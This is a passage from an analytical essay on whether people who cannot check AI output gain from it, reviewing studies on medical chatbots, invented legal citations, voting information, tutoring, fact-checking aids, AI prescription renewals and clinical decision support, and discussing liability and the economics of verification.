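That explanation does not fully account for the losses. Suppose half of the suggestions would raise profit by 10% and half would lower it by 10%. On average, an owner who picks one at random will see no change in profit, and one who picks a good suggestion three-quarters of the time will gain 5%. Being unable to tell good advice from bad would explain why weaker owners gained nothing, but not why they lost. Either the advice was harmful on average, or weaker owners favoured the worse suggestions.

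They may have done so because bad advice was easier to follow. An owner can cut prices the same day, but needs money and a supplier to offer a new product. Some weaker owners might have recognised the better idea but been unable to afford it, so their difficulty would have been in acting on the advice rather than checking it.

Otis and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments used well-defined tasks on which the AI's suggestions were either all helpful or all harmful, so less depended on the user's judgement. Customer support workers also learned within minutes if a fix had failed, whereas a shop owner who cuts prices may wait months for the result. Even then, the owner cannot know what sales would have been at the old price.

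### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, examined more closely where the benefit of AI is lost. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom read short accounts of medical problems, such as a persistent headache, and imagined the symptoms were their own. They chose one of five responses, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that led them to it. Three doctors had agreed on the best response in each of the ten scenarios, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

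Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best response 56.3% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best response about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one a little under half the time.

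| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the rate falls from 95% to 69% during the conversation. Participants' ability to check doesn't explain this 26-point loss, because they cannot pick out a condition that the model never mentions. The rate falls by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer.

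Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to find out what went wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so a doctor would ask about the missing facts. The models also made errors. In one conversation, the model recommended calling both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

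The later loss looks more like a failure to check. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. If they had picked from the models' suggestions at random, about 34% would have been relevant, so they could barely tell good suggestions from bad.

But these participants would have done better by following the AI more closely, as would many of the people who judged ages from photographs. They could name any number of conditions with no penalty for wrong ones, so someone who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have been right about 69% of the time, twice as often as the participants were. The data don't show why participants left out relevant conditions. They may have doubted, forgotten or not understood them, or assumed that naming one was enough.

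Errors about what to do were more dangerous. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Someone who saw only the second answer would have had little reason to doubt it, because lying down is sensible for an ordinary headache.

Some people with no medical training still managed to check the model's answers. One participant seems to have deliberately held back a symptom, then used it to test the conditions the model suggested. Others steered the conversation away from a mistake. Two seem to have judged the model as they would a person, for example by how confident it sounded, which is little evidence of whether it is right.

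Bean and colleagues also ran the experiment with a language model in the role of the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. The gap suggests that much of the loss came from how people talk to the chatbot, and that developers who test a medical chatbot only on simulated patients will overestimate how much it helps real ones.

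The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms and putting the most likely condition first. Participants were also paid £2.25 to read about imaginary illnesses. People with real symptoms know more about how they feel than a written scenario can convey, and they have more reason to read the answer carefully. But they may also be frightened and in a hurry.

### Invented citations in court

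Checking whether a court case exists is much easier, yet people still file documents citing cases that an AI made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with this kind of material. He had found 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the database's entries by type of party. Of 1,492 entries from the United States, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported a similar split in June, when the database had fewer American cases.

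The database cannot show whether people without legal training are more likely to be fooled, because it includes only failures that a court noticed and discussed. Nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI. If people representing themselves filed three times as many AI-assisted documents as lawyers, their 885 failures against lawyers' 587 would mean that they go wrong about half as often per document.

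The number of AI-assisted filings is probably large. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) describes a Stanford University study of civil lawsuits filed in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026. Excluding debt collection cases, more than a third showed signs of AI-assisted writing. These signs are hard to detect reliably in legal documents, which contain a lot of standard wording, and many of these lawsuits may not cite any cases. But if the estimate is roughly right, most AI-assisted filings never reach Charlotin's database. Some will contain no errors, and others will contain errors that nobody noticed.

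Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are many cases, all things considered. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, though the counts for later quarters may still rise as he finds more decisions. If better models are the reason, people are making fewer of these mistakes without becoming better at checking.

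Someone with little legal knowledge can find out whether a case exists by searching for its name in a free database of court records. People who file invented citations may therefore lack a reason to check more than they lack the ability. An invented citation with a plausible name, court and date looks real, and someone preparing their only lawsuit may not know that an AI can make one up. Lawyers usually know this and know where to check, yet they account for two-fifths of the American entries. Two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, had relied on ChatGPT.

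Other legal errors take more expertise to detect. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that AI's mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client. For example, a tenant might argue that the landlord failed to make repairs, and in doing so admit to withholding rent without giving the legally required notice. If every cited case were real, a search would find nothing wrong, and the tenant might never learn why the argument failed. Invented citations probably make up so much of the known harm partly because they are the easiest errors to expose.

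Court filings that cite cases made up by AI cause problems for other people as well as the person who files them. Judges and opposing parties have to look up the cases, much as colleagues have to repair careless AI-written reports. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes this as an added strain on American federal courts, which already have too few judges and a backlog of cases.

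### Voting rules

Rules about when and how to vote are also easy to look up, but an error can be impossible to fix after the deadline. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on a study that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the American elections of November 2026. The researchers tested seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, with questions taken word for word from Google's most common suggested searches.

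Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date on some stated fact. Fewer than half of those errors were likely to do harm, but 5.9% of all answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes one example, in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

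Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. People who asked in Spanish often had no answer to check, because 32% of their attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

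This test measured how often the AI was right (p in the earlier formula), but not what voters did with its answers. Some would have noticed an error or looked up the date elsewhere. The quickest check is the state's election website, but in tests by the States United Democracy Center, ChatGPT and Google's AI directed people there less than half the time. A voter who gets a definite date and no link has little to prompt them to check it.

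### A tutor that helped stronger students more

Knowing more can also help people gain from AI when there is hardly anything to check. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students aged 13 or over in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes to use Gemini as a tutor. For eight weeks, teachers planned about half of their class time around it. Students used it in pairs, and the teacher then led a discussion of what they had learned.

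The classes with Gemini finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead in mathematics, with a confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. Google has an interest in the result, but a separate organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

The benefit grew by 0.195 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of initial mathematical skill. A student who started one standard deviation above the average would have gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and a student who started one below it about 0.06. Ghahramani (2026) acknowledges in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that students who began with stronger skills benefited most.

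This is skill amplification, but poor evidence that the ability to check AI output decides who benefits. Gemini mostly asked guiding questions, and only 2.1% of its messages gave a direct solution, so students had few finished answers to accept or reject. A student who can't follow a guiding question gains nothing from it, even if it contains no errors. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading ability and experience with computers held weaker students back. A more accurate tutor would not remove these obstacles to understanding and using it.

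Weaker students were not clearly worse off, unlike the weaker business owners in Kenya. Their teacher chose the topics, watched them work and went over the main points at the end, so a misunderstanding could be noticed in the same lesson.

### Non-experts who gained

Other recent studies found that AI helped people with little expertise. In the Argentine trial by Cruces and colleagues, the less educated adults gained most from AI, on a task similar to what many owners in Kenya wanted from their adviser. But AI can improve someone's written analysis of a business without improving the business. The participants in Argentina only had to write a good answer, while the Kenyan owners had to choose an idea, carry it out and bear the consequences.

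The consultants who attempted data science with ChatGPT also gained, but on the coding task their gains came largely from partial credit. Partial credit is a reasonable measure of progress in an experiment, but it would be less reassuring to someone who had to run the program.

Evidence also suggests that AI helps inexperienced people attempt things they otherwise would not have. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) analysed registration records for more than 12.8 million new firms in China. After ChatGPT's release, the number of new firms rose more in places that already had strong AI skills. Small firms and first-time founders accounted for the whole increase, and founders in those places had less experience than before.

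However, a new firm may not succeed, and regions with many AI specialists may have been growing for other reasons. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found that the quantity and quality of new ventures diverged after generative AI appeared. This could be because AI removed the obstacles to starting a venture but did not make it easier for founders to judge which ideas were worth pursuing.

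### When there is no expert to ask

Many people cannot consult a good doctor or lawyer, though critics often compare AI advice with what one would say. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by Willison (2025), writes that most people in the United States cannot afford a lawyer, so it is no wonder that those who represent themselves turn to free or cheap AI tools. She also calls it a scandal that these tools have harmed so many of their cases.

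For someone who can't check at all, whether AI helps depends on its accuracy and on what would have happened without it. Let G be what the person gains from right advice and L what they lose from wrong advice, each compared with managing without AI. If the person follows every piece of advice, they benefit on average when

p·G > (1 − p)·L, which means p > L/(G + L)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the AI must be right more than half the time for the user to benefit on average. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, the AI must be right more than 80% of the time.

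The same AI can therefore be good for one person and bad for another, even if neither can spot its errors. Suppose two people ask a chatbot how to register to vote. One would otherwise have gone to the state's election website, so the chatbot saves them a few minutes if it is right, but they could lose their vote if it is wrong. G is tiny and L is large, so even an AI that misleads people only 5.9% of the time is a bad choice. The other person would not have tried to register at all, so they lose almost nothing if the answer is wrong and may get to vote if it is right.

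People without access to an expert often have other useful sources of help. In the medical trial, the control group had search engines and the NHS website, and did better at naming conditions than the people using AI. The weaker owners in Kenya knew their own customers, and the evidence suggests they would have earned more by relying on that knowledge. In Sierra Leone, students had a teacher with or without AI. Qualified teachers are scarce there, but the trial did not test whether Gemini could help a class without one.

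The right way to judge AI help is to compare it with what the user would have done without it. Comparing it with an expert the user cannot reach understates its value to that user, and comparing it with no help at all often overstates it. Nobody seems to have made the right comparison for court cases. A tenant who would have missed the deadline to answer an eviction claim may be better off with an AI-written reply, even if one of its citations is useless. Another tenant, who might have written a plain and accurate account of the facts, may lose the judge's trust by filing a longer document with invented cases in it. If the courts caught the errors, Charlotin's database would probably record both cases as failures.

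## How can AI be deployed to people who cannot check it?

Someone who follows all of an AI's advice benefits only if the AI is accurate enough to outweigh the harm from its errors. A small change extends that condition to people who catch some of the errors. Let B be what a right answer is worth to the user, L the loss from an error they don't notice, and φ the share of the AI's errors they catch. As before, p is how often the AI is right. If a caught error costs nothing, using the AI is better than having no help when

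p·B > (1 − p)(1 − φ)·L

which means

p > L(1 − φ) / (B + L(1 − φ))

Suppose a right answer gains the user 10 points and an unnoticed error loses 100. To break even, a lay user who catches 10% of errors needs an AI that is right 90% of the time (90 ÷ 100), while an expert who catches 80% needs one that is right about 67% of the time (20 ÷ 30).

Teaching the lay user to catch half of the errors would lower their threshold from 90% to 83%. Reducing the loss from 100 to 10 would lower it to 47%. Making errors less harmful can therefore protect lay users more than teaching them to catch more errors.

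The rule leaves out the time spent checking and the extra work caused by errors the user catches, such as having to look for another answer. If checking an answer reduces the user's benefit by 1 and each caught error reduces it by 5, the lay user's threshold rises slightly, to 91%. The expert's rises more, to 74%, because the expert catches more errors.

The rule also measures AI against having no help at all. If the lay user could get something worth 5 from a search engine, the AI would have to be right 95% of the time to be worth using. For an expert who could do the task alone for a net benefit of 9, it would have to be right 97% of the time. An expert with a good alternative can therefore need a more accurate AI than a lay user with none.

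Finally, the rule depends on users accepting every right answer. In practice they reject some, so a warning that makes them suspicious of every answer can harm them more than it helps.

### Choosing tasks where errors do little harm

Utah is the first American state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). The pilot began in January 2026 with a system from Doctronic. TechTarget reports that the system can renew medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. It may not handle controlled substances, start new prescriptions or change a treatment, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

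These limits reduce the likely harm from an error, because the patient has usually taken the medicine before. But a medicine that was safe last year can be dangerous for someone whose kidneys have since worsened, and the patient may have no way of knowing. The state's medical board wants the pilot stopped.

Another approach is to use AI for tasks where people soon find out if it was wrong, such as fixing a printer. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the right answer after each question. Within a few rounds, they were adjusting how much they relied on the AI to match its accuracy. According to the paper, such feedback may be rare in real life. The results of financial or dietary advice come late, and a failed job application can have many causes.

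Somebody still has to decide which tasks are safe, and that is hard to judge from how difficult a task looks, because AI's abilities are uneven (the "jagged frontier"). Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that people have so far mostly adopted AI where they can check the output quickly, as with summaries, images and code. However, a summary is quick to check only for someone who already knows the original.

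### Letting a computer check the output

A person who can't read code can still see whether a program passes its tests, and one who can't follow a formal proof can have a computer check it. But both still need to know that the tests or the theorem match what they wanted.

A shop owner who asks an AI for a program that calculates wages can test it against last year's payslips. Matching results rule out many kinds of error, but if nobody worked on a public holiday last year, the tests don't check holiday pay. The owner could ask the AI to write more tests, but an AI that gets the rules wrong in the program may repeat the mistake in the tests. Likewise, a proof can be valid but prove something slightly different from what the user meant.

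The evidence on non-experts is indirect. ChatGPT helped BCG consultants who had never coded, but hardly anyone's program was fully correct. Most medical and legal questions have no automatic test.

### Showing people the sources

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested what to show people who have to judge factual claims. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and asked online workers, not selected for fact-checking skill, whether each sentence was accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this output.

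The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for workers without help and 73.3% for workers who saw only search results and quotations. The quotations raised workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the fact-checker's verdict was right, and did not measurably lower it where the verdict was wrong. No other version of the help clearly raised average accuracy.

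By a later round, workers had gained practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Such aids may therefore suit beginners best.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also supports showing people sources. Participants checked AI-generated answers against a document. Those who saw passages picked out by a search tool were faster than those who had only the full document, and about as accurate.

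A lay reader can confirm that a quotation is real but may not know what it leaves out. Chanda and colleagues found that even doctors can misjudge sources.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations can make people trust an AI too much. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, some workers saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict as well as the quotations. They were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people who saw an AI's explanation of whether the document supported an answer worked quickly but relied on the AI too much, which made them less accurate.

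*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found the opposite. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| What participants saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
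| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and recover from wrong ones, possibly because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. When people check facts about the world, they may have to trust the facts in the explanation. Neither study tested this difference, but it would explain both results.

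Confidence scores did not help in either experiment. In the LSAT experiment, the probabilities seem to have made people more sceptical of both right and wrong answers. In the fact-checking experiment, workers who saw a verdict with a confidence score relied on the verdict too much when it was wrong. The scores were fairly accurate and were low for all 280 sentences.

Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied on AI less when they had to decide for themselves first. That takes time, and someone who knows nothing about the subject may have no useful first answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* tested several prompts meant to encourage reflection. People were still generally worse at judging AI-written work when it contained planted errors than when it had none.

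### Adding an AI critic

An AI critic looks for errors in another AI's output. In the opening example, suppose a critic finds 80% of the errors that the lay user misses, and the user acts on every warning. Together they catch 82% of errors, and the accuracy the user needs from the first AI falls from 90% to 64%. But if the critic has blind spots similar to the first AI's and finds only 20% of those errors, the required accuracy falls only to 88%. Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, told Murray that using AI to check AI can create a false sense of confidence, because systems that share assumptions can reinforce the same errors.

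The user also has to judge the criticism. Jain and colleagues showed some workers the fact-checker's arguments both for and against a sentence's accuracy. These workers did not rely too much on the AI, but they were no more accurate than workers without help, perhaps because they ignored both arguments. Jain and colleagues also cite a study in which CriticGPT, an AI critic, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the critic alone.

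A critic might therefore help lay users more if its warnings led the system to withhold an answer or send it to an expert, because the user would not have to decide which AI was right.

### Passing hard cases to a person

Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided workers. When workers decided the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident and the AI decided the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the workers also saw the quotations. The workers were not experts, but they were more accurate than the AI on those 280 sentences.

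This method depends on the AI being uncertain when it is wrong. These figures imply that the fact-checker made slightly more than half of its errors on the 1,638 sentences it was more confident about, which it decided without human help.

Utah's prescription-renewal pilot passes difficult cases to doctors. In the first results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors also reviewed the renewal recommendations and agreed with 91% of them. Working alone, the AI would have approved about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests against a doctor's judgement, though some of those renewals might have been harmless. Doctronic, which makes the AI, had earlier said its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune (2026), but the two figures may measure different things. The pilot's sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed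 the recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has started an independent review.

The rules require a doctor to review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. After that, the AI can act alone, and the company checks a random 10% of cases. Both safeguards can miss rare errors. If the AI made a dangerous error in one of every 500 renewals on average, there would be a 61% chance that the first 250 contained none. The random checks help estimate how often the AI errs, but they do not protect patients in the other 90% of cases.

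Doctronic charges patients $4 per renewal and offers a free video visit with a doctor to those the AI does not clear, according to Medical Economics (2026). If the company pays for these visits, it has a financial reason to make the AI refer fewer people. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes pilots by three more companies and the involvement of two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health.

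### Having the AI check the person

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, reverses the usual roles by having AI check clinicians' work. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year of supervised practice. As an officer fills in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult uses GPT-4o to look for mistakes. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one means there is advice the officer can choose to read. With a red alert, the officer must read a warning before continuing but still makes the decision.

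If the tool misses a mistake, the patient gets the care they would have had without it, as long as the officer has not become less careful. A false alarm wastes time and does harm mainly if the officer acts on it. An AI error is therefore likely to do less damage than if the AI had written the diagnosis and the officer had to find the error.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how hard it was to get officers to use the advice. The first version gave advice only when officers asked for it. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. When Penda tested automatic alerts, too many were red, and the team had to relax the criteria so that officers would not start ignoring the alerts.

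Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the newer version. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool. The share of visits in which the first result was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, which suggests officers learned from the alerts. But the study came from Penda and OpenAI, and the reviewers judged written records. A tool that prompts officers to record missing details could improve those records more than it improves care.

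*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of patient outcomes with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit for patients. The low failure rate in both groups also left little room for improvement.

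Officers with the tool did write better records, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. The researchers linked no serious harm to the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The AI cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged 72% of the officers' responses unjustified. Since most of the advice was sound, the officers' more common mistake seems to have been relying on it too little rather than too much.

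Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credited the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

Clinical officers have less training than doctors, but unlike someone with no medical training, they can examine a patient and make a first diagnosis. The same design might help a tenant who writes their own account for a court and asks an AI what is missing, but the Penda studies do not show whether it would.

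### Who does the checking?

Each of these measures moves some of the work of checking to a different person or organisation.

| Measure | Who bears the checking cost | Evidence from non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting AI to low-risk tasks | The provider or regulator that selects and monitors the tasks | Patients use the Utah pilot, but its early results measure agreement with doctors, not patients' health |
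| Tests and formal proofs | Whoever writes the tests or states what to prove | Indirect, from consultants new to coding |
| Sources | The user, who has to read them | Online workers became more accurate, until they had more practice |
| Explanations and confidence scores | The user | Explanations misled online workers but helped people with LSAT questions, while confidence scores did not help |
| AI critics | The provider pays for the second AI, and the user judges its criticism | Opposing AI arguments did not help online workers |
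| Passing hard cases to a person | Whoever pays the reviewer, such as Doctronic | Online workers improved on the AI's results by taking its least confident cases |
| AI checking a person's work | The employer pays for the tool, and the worker deals with the alerts | Only from trained clinical officers |

The measures that require the least effort from users are the most expensive for the provider or employer. This raises the questions of why either would pay for them and whether users or workers can be given a reason to check more carefully.

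### Paying people to check

An employer can reward checking directly if it can see whether people do it. In the model by Huang and colleagues, such a reward leads more workers to check but doesn't make them better at it. Paying the poor checker from the earlier example enough to check with full effort would raise that worker's value to the employer only from 4.9 to 5.1, which is still less than the worker's value when working by hand.

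*When Thinking Pays Off* tested a related idea on 180 online participants, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they answered themselves instead of accepting the AI's suggestion. A third also earned 3 pence, but their bonus for answering themselves was 6 pence and applied only to pictures where the AI's confidence was low.

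The second group's bonus lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 63.2%, while the targeted bonus raised it to 65.3%. On pictures that people usually judged better than the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. But some participants also collected the bonuses without doing the work. In the second group, participants chose to answer themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some agreed with the AI, but others admitted doing it for the money.

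The targeted bonus also slowed people down. That group finished an average of 23.6 pictures, compared with 25.4 for the group without a bonus, and gave about one fewer right answer and one fewer wrong one. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does much more harm than a right answer does good, as in the opening example, but not if the employer mainly wants more right answers.

A bonus costs the employer money and requires extra effort from the worker. These participants were not specialists, but they could recognise everyday objects. A bonus would do much less for someone who couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one however hard they tried.

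### Making providers or employers liable

Liability rules can give companies a reason to check on the user's behalf. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that companies will check too little if they pay for all the checking but bear only part of the harm from errors. Suppose an expert's check costs $2 and prevents a loss of $100 in 5% of cases. The check saves users $5 on average, but the company will pay for it only if it would otherwise bear more than 40% of their losses. One company's checking also produces tools and safety knowledge that others can use, so the company has even less reason to pay the full cost.

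Catalini expects some companies to sell what he calls "liability as a service", in which they do the work with AI and accept the risk of errors. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, but it is unclear whether the company would be responsible for a bad prescription renewal in the way a doctor who signed it would be. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not settled the question, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

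The European Union has gone further with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), its new law on defective products. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by a defective product even if they were not at fault, and the law now covers AI and other software (Inside Privacy). It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). But Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in June that many member states had been slow to write it into national law.

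Liability works only if someone discovers the error. A patient who cannot tell that an AI's advice was wrong may never connect it with a later illness and so never make a claim. The directive makes it easier for people to prove their case, but they first have to suspect that they have one. A wrong answer also does not automatically make the AI a defective product.

Strict liability could also lead companies to stop helping lay users. In the opening example, an AI that is right 95% of the time benefits the lay user by 5 per question on average, but its unnoticed errors cause losses of 4.5 per question. A company that had to pay for those losses would need to charge at least that much, and a free service might refuse such questions instead. People who could afford an expert would lose little, while those with nobody else to ask would lose a tool that helped them on average.

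## Will checking stay scarce as AI improves?

Most ways of protecting users who can't check AI output rely on somebody who can, such as a doctor who takes the hard cases or a programmer who writes the tests. If AI output grows faster than the number of these people, that protection will become more expensive. But a shortage of checkers will matter less if AI rarely makes mistakes, or if machines can do the checking.

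### The case that it will stay scarce

Catalini, Hui and Wu, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task. The cost of having AI do the task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person check the result depends on human limits:

cost to check = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether something worked. A programmer learns within milliseconds that a line of code won't compile, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a new company was a good investment. The delay matters less with experience because an expert can often predict the result.

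Suppose a reviewer earns $60 an hour, the feedback delay is 10 hours and the reviewer's experience is rated 5. The check costs $60 × 10 / 5 = $120, so a company willing to spend $150 will pay for it. If the reviewer's experience were rated 3, the check would cost $200 and the company would skip it. More computing power makes the AI's work cheaper but doesn't change any of these numbers. Hiring better experts doesn't always reduce the cost of checking, because their wages may rise faster than their speed.

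Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as

measurability gap = share of tasks AI can do affordably − share of tasks people can check affordably

In the simplest version of the model, the share of tasks AI can do grows in proportion to computing power until it reaches 100%. If AI can do 30% of tasks and people can check 50%, the gap between the first share and the second is −20 percentage points. If computing power then triples and people can still check 50%, AI can do 90% of tasks and the gap becomes +40 points.

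Even when the gap is negative, people may not be able to check everything AI does, because the two shares may cover different tasks. In the first case, people might be able to check only two-thirds of the tasks AI can do, which would leave 10% of all tasks without an affordable check. After computing power triples, that figure is at least 40%.

Catalini and colleagues also expect expertise to erode in two ways. They call the first the "missing junior loop". Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, so if AI takes over that work, fewer people will learn to check it. In the model,

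long-run experience = (time spent on routine work + time spent practising) ÷ rate at which experience fades

If people spend 60% of their time on routine work, do no practice exercises and lose experience at a rate of 10% a year, their experience settles at 6 units. If AI takes over half of the routine work, it falls to 3 units and every check takes twice as much effort. To prevent this, people would have to spend 30% of their time on exercises that produce nothing for their employer.

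The second is the "codifier's curse", in which experts who correct an AI's work create training data that help AI do more of their job. An expert who refuses achieves little if another accepts the pay. The first customer support assistant is a modest example, since its developer trained it on chats by the company's best workers.

Catalini and colleagues do not test this theory empirically. To support the missing junior loop, they cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. Other evidence is mixed. Statistics Canada found no broad sign that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics (2026). Even if AI has reduced junior employment, that would not show a shortage of people who can check its work.

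The theory also depends on assumptions that could be wrong. In the model, people gain experience only by doing or practising tasks, never by checking them, so a junior lawyer who spent all day finding faults in AI-written contracts would learn nothing. Catalini and colleagues also assume that an AI checker usually shares the blind spots of the AI it checks. If the two AIs' errors were mostly independent, AI checks could become cheaper along with the rest of AI's work, and checking might keep up with AI output.

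The conclusion that checking will stay scarce follows partly from a definition. Any check a machine can carry out, such as running a test on a program, counts in the model as work AI can do. The checking left to people is whatever machines can't do, so it will always be limited by human time. How much of it there will be is an empirical question.

### The case that it will become less scarce

AI makes far fewer mistakes than it did a year ago. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%. But a client would have received worse work than a professional's on more than half of the projects,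 so anyone who commissions this kind of work from an AI still has good reason to check it.

Models are much more reliable on short, simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had previously got wrong. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

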